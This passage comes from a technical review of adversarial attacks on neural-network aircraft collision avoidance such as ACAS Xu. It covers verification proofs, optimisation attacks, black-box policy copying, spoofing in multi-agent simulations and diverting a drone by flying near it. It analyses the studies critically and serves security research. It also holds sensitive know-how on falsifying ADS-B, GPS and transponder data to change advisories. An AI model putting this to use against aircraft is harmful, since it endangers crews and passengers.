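Larger budgets took much longer to check. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for a budget of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1.

The paper doesn't give the unit of the budget, which determines how reassuring the table is. If the budgets apply to inputs rescaled to a range of length 1, 0.025 is about 1,520 ft of distance, 9 degrees in each angle and 28 to 30 ft/s in each speed, and the network would tolerate large errors even at its two weaker points. If they apply to the raw inputs, 0.025 is 0.3 inches of distance, 1.4 degrees and a negligible change in speed, and the two weaker points would be fragile.

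Five points is also a very small sample. Even if Katz and colleagues had drawn them at random, two failures out of five at 0.05 would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

A point near the boundary between two advisories also fails this test at a very small budget, though the failure is often harmless. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proposed limiting the change in the scores instead. A point passes if no perturbation within the budget can change any advisory's score by as much as a chosen tolerance. They write the tolerance as ε and the perturbation budget as δ.

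Tests on one network used five arbitrary points and a fixed budget of 0.018. Three points passed at all three tolerances (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03), one passed at 0.02 and 0.03, and one passed only at 0.03. That last proof took more than ten hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on five. A tolerance of 0.01 makes sense only for rescaled scores, since one of the tests in *Reluplex* uses a score limit of 1,500. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the inputs were rescaled as well.

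The score test shows that the network is smooth near a point, but the advisory can still change there if the two best scores differ by less than twice the tolerance. Katz and colleagues would have preferred to prove smoothness for all points at once. That requires two copies of the network in one problem, one for each of two nearby observations, and their solver could handle this only for networks with a few dozen units.

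### Proofs for whole regions

Proofs can also cover a region of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one point. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested ten such properties. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never give "clear of conflict" the best score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. To obtain an advisory that such a proof excludes, an attacker must move the observation out of the region it covers.

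The regions are narrow, however, and some cover situations where it is already too late to act. In the head-on property, the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 ft apart and each flies at 960 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. Another property guarantees "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left, but only at distances of 250 to 400 ft, which is inside the 500 ft that defines an NMAC. A third is more useful because it guarantees "strong left" at distances of 2,000 to 7,000 ft and speeds of up to 150 ft/s, which leaves at least six seconds to act.

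One search found an actual error. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either continue with "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict", but the solver found an observation for which it did neither. The network disagreed with the table for that observation, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) derived its input regions from data. For one of the 45 networks, it used 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advisories. An algorithm grouped nearby inputs into clusters and kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one advisory, which produced 7,100 clusters of at least two inputs and 146 single inputs. If all the known inputs in a dense cluster have the same correct advisory, the points between them probably should too, so a different advisory from the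 network there is likely to be a mistake rather than a legitimate boundary.

They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each. For every wrong advisory in turn, it searched for a point at which that advisory scored better than the correct one:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong advisory | 18 |
| Proved safe against some, time ran out for the rest | 9 |
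| Time ran out for all | 3 |
| Found a point with a wrong advisory | 6 |

These add up to 36, and Gopinath and colleagues don't account for the remaining four.

The 18 proofs cover less than they seem to. The 40 clusters are only about 0.6% of the 7,100, and they are the densest ones, where the network should do best. The proofs also cover only part of each cluster, because the clustering used straight-line distance, which can't be written as linear constraints for the solver. Gopinath and colleagues instead limited the sum of the sizes of the changes to the five inputs. In five dimensions, the resulting region has only about 5% of the volume of a ball with the same radius. They acknowledge that a proof holds only for the part they checked.

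### When is a changed advisory an error?

The solver's six examples weren't all errors. A cluster spans a range of headings and speeds, and the solver may combine a heading from one part with speeds from another. No known input near such a point has that combination, so the correct advisory is uncertain.

The networks' developers therefore suggested counting a wrong advisory only if the input has the same relative heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network handles correctly, and differs only in the distance and angle to the intruder. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with the heading and both speeds fixed, first at the values of the cluster's centre and then at the cluster's most common combination. For two of the six clusters, the solver proved that no such input exists, but it found wrong advisories in the other four. In the examples they show, the network chose "strong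 left" instead of "strong right" twice, "strong right" instead of "strong left" once, and "strong right" instead of "clear of conflict" once.

The developers agreed that these were genuine errors, but replied that ACAS Xu is fairly robust and that the examples were small-range or border cases, which they didn't consider interesting or crucial.

This reply is reasonable for accidental errors. In a nearly symmetrical head-on encounter, left and right are about equally good, so swapping them does little harm. The reply is less convincing against an attacker, who can wait for a border case or steer the observation towards one. A reversed turn at short range may also leave no time for a correction. Gopinath and colleagues don't report how much worse the chosen advisory scored in the original table, which one would need to know to judge the four clusters.

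The criterion is also better suited to accidental errors than to attacks. It excludes false headings and speeds, but an attacker who can falsify an aircraft's position may be able to falsify its velocity too. The examples the developers set aside could therefore matter for security even if they matter little in ordinary operation.

### Finding the smallest change with ReLUSyn

Reluplex answers whether a harmful change exists within a given budget. Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, instead look for the smallest harmful change and for the inputs an attacker would have to alter. They write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the standard form, each hidden unit gets a variable b that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. With z as the incoming sum, y as the outgoing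 value and M as a very large number, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M·(1 − b), y ≤ M·b

If b is 1, they force y to equal z, and if b is 0, they force y to be 0. Kashyap and colleagues leave this step to Gurobi, a commercial solver that handles the maximum function directly. The rest of the program is

minimise |Δx₁| + |Δx₂| + … + |Δx₅|

subject to three conditions:

- the network, given the altered inputs x + Δx, scores the attacker's chosen advisory best
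- no change exceeds 5 in size
- inputs that the attacker can't reach stay unchanged

The attack is white-box because its constraints include the network's weights. Kashyap and colleagues assume that the attacker can read these weights, but concede that such access is difficult to obtain for safety-critical systems.

They report these results for ACAS Xu, where success means the chosen wrong advisory scored best. The last column is explained after the table.

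| Altered inputs | Attempts | Successes | Mean solve time | Successes if one input did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 s | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 549 s | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 1,452 s | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5,029 s | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7,229 s | 2 |

The success counts look wrong in two ways. They add up to 33, but Kashyap and colleagues write 32 in their text and about 40 in their introduction. Altering five inputs also succeeded less often than altering four, which can't be a property of the network, because an attacker who may alter five inputs can leave one unchanged and repeat any attack that worked with four.

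The number of attempts helps explain both oddities. Choosing one of the five inputs and one of the four wrong advisories gives 20 possible attempts. Choosing two inputs gives 40, because there are ten pairs. The first four rows therefore match a test of a single encounter. But there is only one way to choose all five inputs, so the last row should have 4 attempts, not 20.

Suppose that altering one input was enough to produce two of the four wrong advisories, and altering the others never helped. That input belongs to 4 of the pairs, 6 of the triples, 4 of the sets of four and the one set of five. Each of these counts twice, once for each advisory, which gives the last column of the table. (Two different inputs, each producing a different wrong advisory, would give the same numbers.) The column matches the reported successes in every row but one, and its total of 32 matches the text. The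 9 is therefore probably a mistake for 8, and the success rate with five inputs is probably 2 out of 4. The rate would then rise steadily from 10% with one input to 50% with five.

If this is right, the 32 successes are two weaknesses in one encounter, counted many times, and they don't mean that altering three inputs has a 30% chance of fooling ACAS Xu. The experiment may also have missed some weaknesses, since Kashyap and colleagues report that the solver often ran out of time on their more complex networks.

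How much the bound of 5 limits the attack depends on its unit. Kashyap and colleagues remark that input normalisation masks small changes in the sensor values, which suggests that the bound applies to the raw values before rescaling. In raw units, it allows trivial errors of 5 ft in a distance of up to 60,760 ft and 5 ft/s in speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s. But it also allows an error of 5 radians (286 degrees) in each of the two angles, which is enough to make the intruder appear on the other side of the aircraft. If the bound applied to rescaled inputs, it would be five times the full range of every input and would not limit the attack.

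If the attack used raw units, only the angles could change by a meaningful amount, which would also fit the pattern of successes. The successes may therefore come from large errors in an angle. The minimisation finds the smallest change that works, but that change may still be large, and Kashyap and colleagues don't report the sizes. Unless the attacker sets different weights, an error of one radian also counts the same in the minimisation as an error of one foot.

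Kashyap and colleagues also tried to control how the network ranked the advisories below the top one, since an unusual ranking might reveal an attack. They succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts when they specified the top two advisories in order, and in none of 25 when they specified the order of all five.

The mean solve times range from under two minutes to about two hours. The longest mean is 7,229 seconds, but the text gives nearly the same figure as a maximum. An attacker would need to prepare such changes before the encounter.

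### Does one wrong advisory lead to a collision?

All the results so far concern a single decision, but ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 ft/s towards an oncoming intruder and needs a strong left turn of 3 degrees per second. An attacker causes a strong right turn for the first second, after which the network sees the true state again and turns left. The table shows how far the aircraft moves to the left of its original track:

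| Time left | Correct from the start | Wrong for the first second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 1,910 ft | 1,560 ft |
| 10 s | 510 ft | 320 ft |

The error hardly matters with 20 seconds left, but with 10 seconds left it turns a narrow escape into a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if the intruder keeps flying straight and the aircraft are at the same altitude.

A wrong advisory can persist after the attack ends, which this calculation does not account for. The previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks produces the next one, and according to *Reluplex* the networks are strongly biased towards repeating it. An attacker who forces "strong right" once therefore makes it more likely in the following second, even if the next observation is correct.

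The networks can also fail without an attacker. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, followed whole encounters in closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Researchers worked backwards from a set of states with a near mid-air collision (NMAC), calculating every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. They then ran the networks to check which of these earlier states would have produced the advisory needed for that step, discarded the rest and repeated the process. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where ACAS Xu isn't yet active, there is a complete path from a safe start to a collision. To keep the number of states finite, they rounded positions,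 speeds and headings to a grid. Where they couldn't prove this rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system as well.

An attacker doesn't always have to introduce a weakness, because in some encounters the networks' advisories lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) even when the observations are accurate. Bak and Tran's method shows that such encounters exist but doesn't measure how common they are. In simulation, the networks of Julian and colleagues were about as safe as the lookup table they approximate.

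### What closed-loop proofs guarantee

Julian and Kochenderfer worked in the other direction, from the start of an encounter forwards. They analysed the two research systems they had built on the model of ACAS X, not the ACAS Xu networks themselves. Their method, called reachability analysis, has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells, 74.1 million of them for the turning system.
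2. For each cell, use a verification tool to list every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin. For each cell and each listed advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this area as reachable.
4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If it never includes an NMAC, the system is safe.

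The method conservatively assumes that the network may give any advisory listed for a cell anywhere in that cell, even if the advisory occurs only in one corner. A proof of safety therefore holds for the real network, within the assumed limits on how the aircraft move. A failed proof doesn't show that a collision is possible, since the dangerous path may exist only in the approximation.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe under tight assumptions, then relaxed these one at a time:

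| System | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climb and descent | Acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Safe, at least 101 ft apart vertically when horizontal separation is lost |
| Climb and descent | Acceleration within 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| Climb and descent | Pilot up to 3 seconds late | No proof, but safe with a rule against repeated reversals |
| Turning | Both aircraft turn exactly as expected, and the intruder flies straight | Safe, at least 1,046 ft apart |
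| Turning | Turn rates slightly different | No proof, but a retrained network is safe up to 0.2 degrees per second |
| Turning | Intruder as fast as the ownship | No proof |
| Turning | Observed position wrong by up to 5% of the distance | No proof |

These assumptions are much narrower than those behind the decision table. The table's designers allowed for an intruder that turns at up to 1 degree per second, while the proof for the original turning network holds only if the intruder flies straight. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that the table balances the probability of an NMAC against the cost of needless alerts, whereas a proof fails if an NMAC is possible at all. The proof for the turning system also covers only one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. No proof of this kind can succeed if the intruder is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the ownship,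 because it can then chase the ownship into an NMAC.

In the turning system, the network could ignore an intruder until it entered a circle with a radius of 6,800 ft, centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship, and still provably avoid an NMAC. The circle reaches 11,600 ft ahead, which is about 30 seconds away for these two aircraft flying head-on. This suggests that the network could recover from wrong advisories given before the intruder enters the circle. The proof failed for a slightly smaller circle.

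The last row of the table comes closest to an adversarial perturbation. To account for sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell by 5% of the distance to its centre before listing the possible advisories. At a distance of 10,000 ft, this allows a position error of 500 ft in each direction. A proof would have covered every error of this size, including errors that an attacker chooses anew each second.

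The proof failed because many of the enlarged cells contained both "strong left" and "strong right", whatever the previous advisory. The network could therefore reverse its advice repeatedly until the aircraft came too close. An attacker would want this behaviour, but the failed proof doesn't show that an attacker could cause it. The experiment didn't prove safety with sensor error included, although Julian and Kochenderfer write in their introduction that reachability analysis can do so. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily, or forbidding repeated ones, but report no proof with either change. They also assumed no error in the intruder's heading, so even a successful proof wouldn't have covered an attacker who falsifies both position and heading.

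Kashyap and colleagues attacked a smaller collision avoidance network, which has the same five layers of 25 units as the turning system, and changed its advisory in 20 of 28 attempts. This does not contradict the proof that the turning system is safe, because the proof assumes true observations.

Another objection to reachability analysis is that it marks a state as reachable however unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) For a cell c, the limit is

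P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c' | c, a)·P(c')

Here A(c) is the list of advisories the network could give in cell c, and T is the probability of moving to cell c' after advisory a. Cells that contain an NMAC have an NMAC probability of 1. The formula treats the aircraft's motion as random, with probabilities T, but always uses the worst advisory in A(c).

This mixture suits attacks better than a purely probabilistic calculation, because wind and pilots behave more or less randomly while an attacker picks the most harmful error. If A(c) also included every advisory that an attacker could cause within a given budget, P(c) would be an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC under attack. This would extend the work of Katz and colleagues, who designed the method for uncertain aircraft motion.

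## Can an attacker succeed without access to the network?

Wang et al. and Kashyap et al. gave their attackers the network's weights, which a manufacturer would normally keep secret. An attacker without the weights needs another way to find out how the network responds.

| Route | What the attacker needs instead of the weights | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute network | Examples of observations and the manoeuvres the target chose | The observation |
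| A copy learned from observed flight | Recorded tracks, and a simulator in which to train the copy | The observation |
| Trial and error | A simulator that runs the target resolver or a close model of it | The observation |
| Hostile flying | An aircraft, and a good prediction of the target's response | The real traffic |

### Perturbations from a substitute network

A perturbation computed on a substitute network transfers to the target if the two networks have similar slopes around the observation being perturbed. Networks that learn the same task often have similar slopes, but this isn't guaranteed.

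*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) presents a general method for attacking groups of cooperating agents without access to their networks. The attacker sees only the agents' observations and the actions that follow, and uses proxy agents to compute the perturbations. The paper calls this a strict black-box setting, but access to the observations is a strong assumption for aircraft. A conflict resolver assembles its observation on board from received broadcasts, its own sensors and its destination, and an outsider can reconstruct only part of it.

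*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who can read and alter observations from one who can only alter them. It compares the first to someone who intercepts messages in transit and the second to someone who spoofs a satellite navigation signal. Both attackers know the number of agents, the length of each observation and the range of its values. An attacker who spoofs aircraft would fall between the two, because anyone with a receiver can pick up the position broadcasts but not the rest of the observation. The paper assumes the attacker can inject false values and studies only how to choose them.

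The attacker may also not know how the manufacturer trained the resolver. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) tests whether attacks transfer between agents with different training algorithms and programmes. A manufacturer could run the same test on a resolver. If attacks transfer easily, keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

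ACAS Xu is a favourable case for transferring attacks between networks, because all its networks imitate the same tables. Julian and colleagues' networks preserved 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, so two such networks should agree on at least 80% of them. Anyone attacking a product based on the tables could use the public research networks as substitutes. A false observation that crosses a boundary in the table, say from "weak left" to "weak right", would probably change the advisory of the table itself and of every network that copies it accurately. One that exploits an error in only one network probably wouldn't transfer.

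### Could an attacker copy a policy from ADS-B broadcasts?

In their paper on policy switching, Panda and Guo attack a drone's network with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires the network's weights. They argue that an attacker could infer the policy from ADS-B, the unencrypted radio broadcasts in which aircraft report their satellite-derived position and velocity. The attacker would use adversarial imitation learning, and they cite the 2016 paper by Ho and Ermon that introduced this technique.

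This kind of imitation learning trains two networks against each other. The copy flies in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the recorded behaviour. The copy earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as recorded, and training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. The standard method needs recorded pairs of observations and actions.

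ADS-B gives an attacker only some of the data needed to copy Panda and Guo's own drone. If the nearest obstacle is another aircraft that broadcasts, the attacker can calculate its relative position and velocity, which make up six of the network's nine inputs. The other three give the relative position of the goal, which ADS-B doesn't transmit. The attacker can determine the goal from a completed flight, but has to guess it for a drone still in the air.

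The outputs are harder to recover, because the broadcasts show only the drone's route, not the three settings that the network passes to the path planner. To recover the settings, the attacker would have to know the planner's formulas and work backwards from the route. Far from any obstacle, the settings barely affect the route, so data from most ordinary flight would be almost useless for training the copy. Wang and colleagues' resolver would be easier to imitate, because the turns and speed changes it chooses show up directly in the broadcast velocity.

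Even a copy that reproduces every recorded decision can mislead the attacker. In the earlier three-input example, the resolver's preference for a safe turn was 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + c. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ were equal in every recorded flight, perhaps because all the traffic followed the same route. A copy that has learned

2x₁ + 5x₂ − x₃ + c

then fits the recordings perfectly, because both formulas reduce to 2x₁ + 4x₂ + c when x₂ equals x₃. According to the copy's gradient, the attacker should lower x₁ and x₂ and raise x₃. With a budget of 0.03, this changes the real preference by −0.06 − 0.03 + 0.09 = 0, so the attack has no effect. An attacker with the true weights could lower the preference by 0.18. Recordings of more varied traffic would remove the ambiguity, but the attacker has no control over what other aircraft do.

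Panda and Guo compute their attacks on the drone's actual network rather than on such a copy, so their results show what an attacker could do after stealing the policy, not that the theft is feasible. They could test the claim in their own simulator by recording the broadcasts, training a copy, computing perturbations on it and applying them to the original. Comparing the resulting conflicts with those from a white-box attack and from random errors of the same size would show how useful the copy is to an attacker.

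The paper also includes a spoofing test that needs no knowledge of the network. At every step, the test adds a random bias of between 0.04 and 0.06 units to the drone's own position, which is at most 4% of the drone's 1.5-unit protection radius. This measures how well the drone tolerates a small, steady error, but the error isn't chosen to exploit the network.

### One spoofed aircraft among many

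An attacker can also train a second agent by trial and error to choose the false observations. This needs no gradient, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target resolver's internals. Someone who bought a drone and could run its software in a simulator might do this without extracting the weights, though the simulator's accuracy would limit how well the attack worked.

In the MIT master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, Pieper (2024) demonstrated an attack on simulated aircraft without access to the target's internals. Advanced air mobility means transport by new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically. The attack ran in AAM-Gym, a testbed for artificial intelligence in this kind of traffic that Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

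The aircraft in Pieper's thesis are cooperative agents trained together in the same airspace by multi-agent reinforcement learning. The attacker falsifies one agent's observations, while the others still receive true data. Pieper's method constructs the false observations without access to the targeted aircraft's learning or control mechanism. Pieper focuses on weaknesses in surveillance equipment such as ADS-B and assumes that the attacker can already corrupt the target's data.

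Using standard aviation safety metrics, Pieper found that spoofing one aircraft raised the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which reduced safety compliance at multiple traffic densities.

In such an experiment, an NMAC rate averaged over all aircraft understates the danger to a spoofed aircraft more as traffic gets denser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spoofed aircraft has an NMAC on 10% of its flights and every other aircraft on 1%. The average is 1.9% in a group of ten aircraft and 1.18% in a group of fifty, although the danger to the spoofed aircraft is the same. In practice, denser traffic also puts more neighbours in the spoofed aircraft's way, which raises its risk and pushes the average up. Reporting the spoofed aircraft's rate separately would keep these effects apart.

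As a defence, Pieper trained the agents with a minimax criterion. In general form, such training looks for the policy settings θ that solve

max over θ of [ min over δ of E(total reward with settings θ and false observations δ) ]

The inner minimum finds the most damaging false observations for a given policy, and the outer maximum finds the policy that scores highest under its own worst attack. Suppose one policy scores 10 points with true observations and 2 under the worst attack, while another scores 8 and 6. Ordinary training selects the first, while minimax training selects the second, giving up 2 points with true observations to gain 4 under the worst attack.

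Agents given minimax training were more robust to spoofing and complied better with the safety metrics, though the thesis's abstract doesn't give the size of either improvement. These findings support the claim that an attacker can do harm without knowing the network's internals. They don't establish how that harm compares with the harm from a white-box attack, or how much of the lost safety the training restored. Pieper also suggests validating and filtering the incoming signals, so minimax training isn't meant to be the only defence.

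*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) also studies drones that receive corrupted position broadcasts, and reports near-zero collision rates at corruption levels of up to 35%. But it derives the perturbation from the agents' value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation. A designer can use this method to test or train a resolver, but an outsider wouldn't have the function.

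In Pieper's setting, the other aircraft can partly protect the spoofed one by moving out of its way. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this response into an attack on agents trained to respect safety limits. The attack has two stages:

1. Choose harmful actions for the compromised agents, assuming that the others respond, within limits, in the way that reduces the danger most.
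2. For each compromised agent, find a small change to its observation that makes its network choose an action close to the harmful one.

On several multi-agent benchmarks, this raised safety costs more than earlier attacks did, while the agents performed their task about as well as before. An operator who monitored only task performance could miss the attack. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only linearly with the perturbation budget. The actual damage may grow more slowly than the bound. The attack uses white-box access to the agents' policies and to a network that estimates their future safety costs, so the results don't show what an attacker without that access could do.

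### Diverting a drone by flying near it

An attacker can manipulate a collision avoidance system by flying near the aircraft it protects, without sending any false data. *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) simulates a delivery drone that obeys ACAS Xu and an attacking drone that tries to drive it into an area where someone could capture it. The attacker only has to position itself so that ACAS Xu turns the delivery drone in the desired direction.

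The simulation is two-dimensional and has no obstacles. The delivery drone flies at a constant 400 ft/s. At each step, the attacker can change its own speed by up to 200 ft/s and its own heading by up to 90 degrees. ACAS Xu then issues an advisory, and the delivery drone turns by 8.6 degrees for a weak advisory or 17.2 degrees for a strong one. When the delivery drone is clear of conflict, it turns back towards its destination by up to 17.2 degrees.

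The attacker learned by trial and error over 6 million steps. It earned a reward only when the delivery drone came closer to the interception area than ever before, without also reaching a new closest point to its destination. The reward grew with each consecutive step of progress, which favoured diverting the drone steadily rather than in short bursts. For example, six uninterrupted steps of 100 ft would earn 100 + 200 + … + 600 = 2,100 points, but two separate runs of three steps would earn only 1,200.

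Bertoin and colleagues trained three attackers with different top speeds and tested them in 100,000 simulated encounters from varying starting positions.

| Attacker's top speed | Share of the target's speed | Successful diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ft/s | 75% | under 1% |
| 600 ft/s | 150% | 34% or 37% |
| 1,000 ft/s | 250% | 94% |

The paper gives two figures for the middle attacker, one in its text and the other in its table. It prints the slowest attacker's success rate as "more than 1%", but the text describes success as very rare, so this should probably read "less than 1%".

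The middle attacker's rate depends heavily on where it starts. If the delivery drone is a distance d from its destination and flies at speed v, it needs d/v seconds to get there. In that time, an attacker with top speed w can fly

R = (w/v)·d

An attacker that starts within R of the destination can therefore get there first. R is 1.5d for the middle attacker and 2.5d for the fastest, and both almost always succeeded from inside it. The slowest attacker almost never succeeded, even from inside its radius of 0.75d, because the delivery drone outran it. In one successful diversion, the middle attacker approached at full speed, slowed to roughly the delivery drone's speed to steer it more precisely, and accelerated briefly when it began to lose control. Even the fastest attacker sometimes failed when the delivery drone started too close to its destination, or when the destination lay between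 the drone and the interception area.

The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, but it does have inside information, namely the delivery drone's destination and last advisory. It also observes the positions and velocities of both drones. An outsider could track the delivery drone and often deduce the advisory from how sharply it turned, although the drone also turns when returning to its route. The destination would be harder to guess. Bertoin and colleagues don't test an attacker without the destination and last advisory.

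The simulated flight dynamics also favor the attacker. The simulator adds the velocity in feet per second to the position once per step, so a step appears to last one second. Turning 90 degrees in a second at 600 ft/s would take about 29 times the acceleration of gravity, and 1,000 ft/s is about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at sea level. The trained attackers may not use the sharpest turns they are allowed, but nothing in the simulation prevents them. The delivery drone also turns almost six times as fast as the ACAS Xu advisories specify (1.5 and 3 degrees per second), so each advisory pushes it much further off course than it should, though the drone can also turn back faster. The experiment shows that the principle works in simulation, but its success rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against real drones.

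Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this attack changes the real situation rather than the drone's observations of it, so ACAS Xu is right to turn the drone away. The attack has no perturbation budget, and only the attacker's speed and agility limit what the drone observes. Authenticating the broadcasts would not prevent it, because they contain no false data.

The attack doesn't depend on a neural network. Members of the standards bodies can run the official ACAS Xu tables in the simulator, and others can use a substitute model. A network that reproduced the tables perfectly would still be vulnerable, so the result is evidence about predictable avoidance rules rather than the sensitivity of learned ones.

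Bertoin and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to ACAS Xu always giving the same advice in the same situation. Random variation might make the drone harder to steer, but the drone would still have to turn away from an aircraft on a collision course. The researchers propose training the avoidance policy and the attacker against each other, and using learned attackers to look for such weaknesses before certification. A better policy might make the drone land or turn back when the same aircraft keeps forcing it off course. Ignoring the attacker and holding course would risk a real collision.

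## Can an attacker change what an aircraft observes?

Researchers who attack learned resolvers usually edit the numbers in the observation in a simulator. In a real aircraft, those numbers come from instruments and radio signals, so an attacker has to falsify the signals first.

### Where each number comes from

An aircraft works out its position from satellite navigation signals such as GPS. It can measure its speed, heading and altitude with its own instruments, which a distant radio transmitter can't interfere with.

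An aircraft gets most of its information about other aircraft by radio, partly from ADS-B broadcasts. A receiver can't tell from an ADS-B message alone whether the sender is an aircraft or is where it claims to be. Up to 45% of these messages are lost in busy airspace, according to *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022).

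Aircraft also carry a transponder, a radio unit that replies to questions from ground radar and from other aircraft. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, questions nearby transponders and calculates the range R from the time ΔT between question and reply:

R = (c/2)·(ΔT − 128 µs)

Here c is the speed of light, and 128 microseconds is the fixed delay that the standard prescribes before a modern transponder replies. Halving the result accounts for the return trip. TCAS measures the bearing from the direction the reply arrives from, but reads the other aircraft's altitude from the reply itself. An attacker can therefore report any altitude, but has to interfere with a physical measurement to falsify the range or bearing.

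Onboard radar and cameras can detect aircraft that transmit nothing. Radar measures distance and direction, while a camera mainly measures direction. On the ground, primary radar times the echo of its own beam, and secondary radar interrogates transponders much as TCAS does. Both feed the controller's screen, so an onboard resolver can use their data only if someone sends it to the aircraft.

| Source | What it supplies | Authenticated? | Possible cross-check |
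|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Own position and velocity | No, for the civil GPS signal | Onboard instruments, ground beacons, ground radar |
| ADS-B | Position, velocity and altitude, as the other aircraft reports them | No | Transponder range and bearing, radar |
| Transponder replies | Measured range and bearing, reported altitude | No | ADS-B, radar |
| Onboard radar and cameras | Measured direction and, for radar, distance | No message to authenticate | ADS-B, transponder replies |
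| Ground radar | Measured position, plus the altitude in transponder replies | Echoes carry no message, and replies are unauthenticated | Primary radar against secondary |

Checking ADS-B messages against TCAS measurements would catch false ranges more reliably than false bearings. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the TCAS specification allows bearing errors of up to 27 degrees. If a false ADS-B message shifted an aircraft's reported position sideways but kept it 10,000 ft from the receiver, the measured range would still match, and a bearing check that tolerates 27 degrees of error would accept a shift of about 4,700 ft. The same shift towards or away from the receiver would be obvious, because TCAS measures range far more accurately than bearing.

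To change all 20 inputs to Wang and colleagues' resolver, an attacker would have to reach several sources. The 12 inputs about other aircraft would probably come from ADS-B, the six about the ownship from satellite navigation and onboard instruments, and the two about the destination from the flight plan. An attacker who can only send false ADS-B messages could therefore change just the 12 inputs about other aircraft.

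For ACAS Xu, altitude is the easiest value to falsify. It affects τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, which helps determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. Katz and colleagues tested robustness within a single network, so their results don't cover attacks that make the system use the wrong one.

### Phantom aircraft, blocked signals and shifted positions

An attacker can create a phantom aircraft without interfering with genuine signals, by transmitting messages or replies that appear to come from an aircraft that doesn't exist. If a resolver observes only the three nearest aircraft, a nearby phantom's values also replace those of a real aircraft in the observation.

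Replacing an aircraft 30,000 ft away with a phantom 3,000 ft away is a much larger change than the perturbations in the earlier experiments. With ACAS Xu's inputs rescaled to a range of length 1, it changes the distance input by 0.44, whereas Wang and colleagues' timed attacks had a budget of 0.03.

Blocking, or jamming, drowns out a genuine signal. The resolver then either stops observing the aircraft or continues with its last known position, as it does after ordinary packet loss. The attacker chooses when this happens but has little control over what the resolver observes instead.

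A fine perturbation requires the attacker to shift a real aircraft's reported position. The false value has to stay close to the true one, and the true one must not reach the resolver as well. From outside the aircraft, an attacker could try to achieve this in two ways:

- Block each genuine message and send an altered one in its place, which combines jamming with spoofing and has to work again at every update.
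- Spoof the satellite signals that the other aircraft receives, so that it broadcasts a wrong position in good faith.

Satellite navigation spoofing is hard to target at individual aircraft. Every receiver captured by a single spoofing transmitter computes the same false position, so two aircraft several miles apart would both report being in the same place. An attacker with access to the onboard equipment could avoid this problem by altering the data directly, but that would not be a radio attack.

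The main studies of attacks on TCAS and its successor concern phantom aircraft and the loss of collision avoidance protection. None of them shifted the apparent position of a real aircraft.

### An attempt without a TCAS unit

TCAS issues traffic advisories, which warn the crew about a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which instruct them to climb, descend or level off. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise, and some airliners fly it automatically. An attacker who triggers a false one could therefore change an aircraft's flight path.

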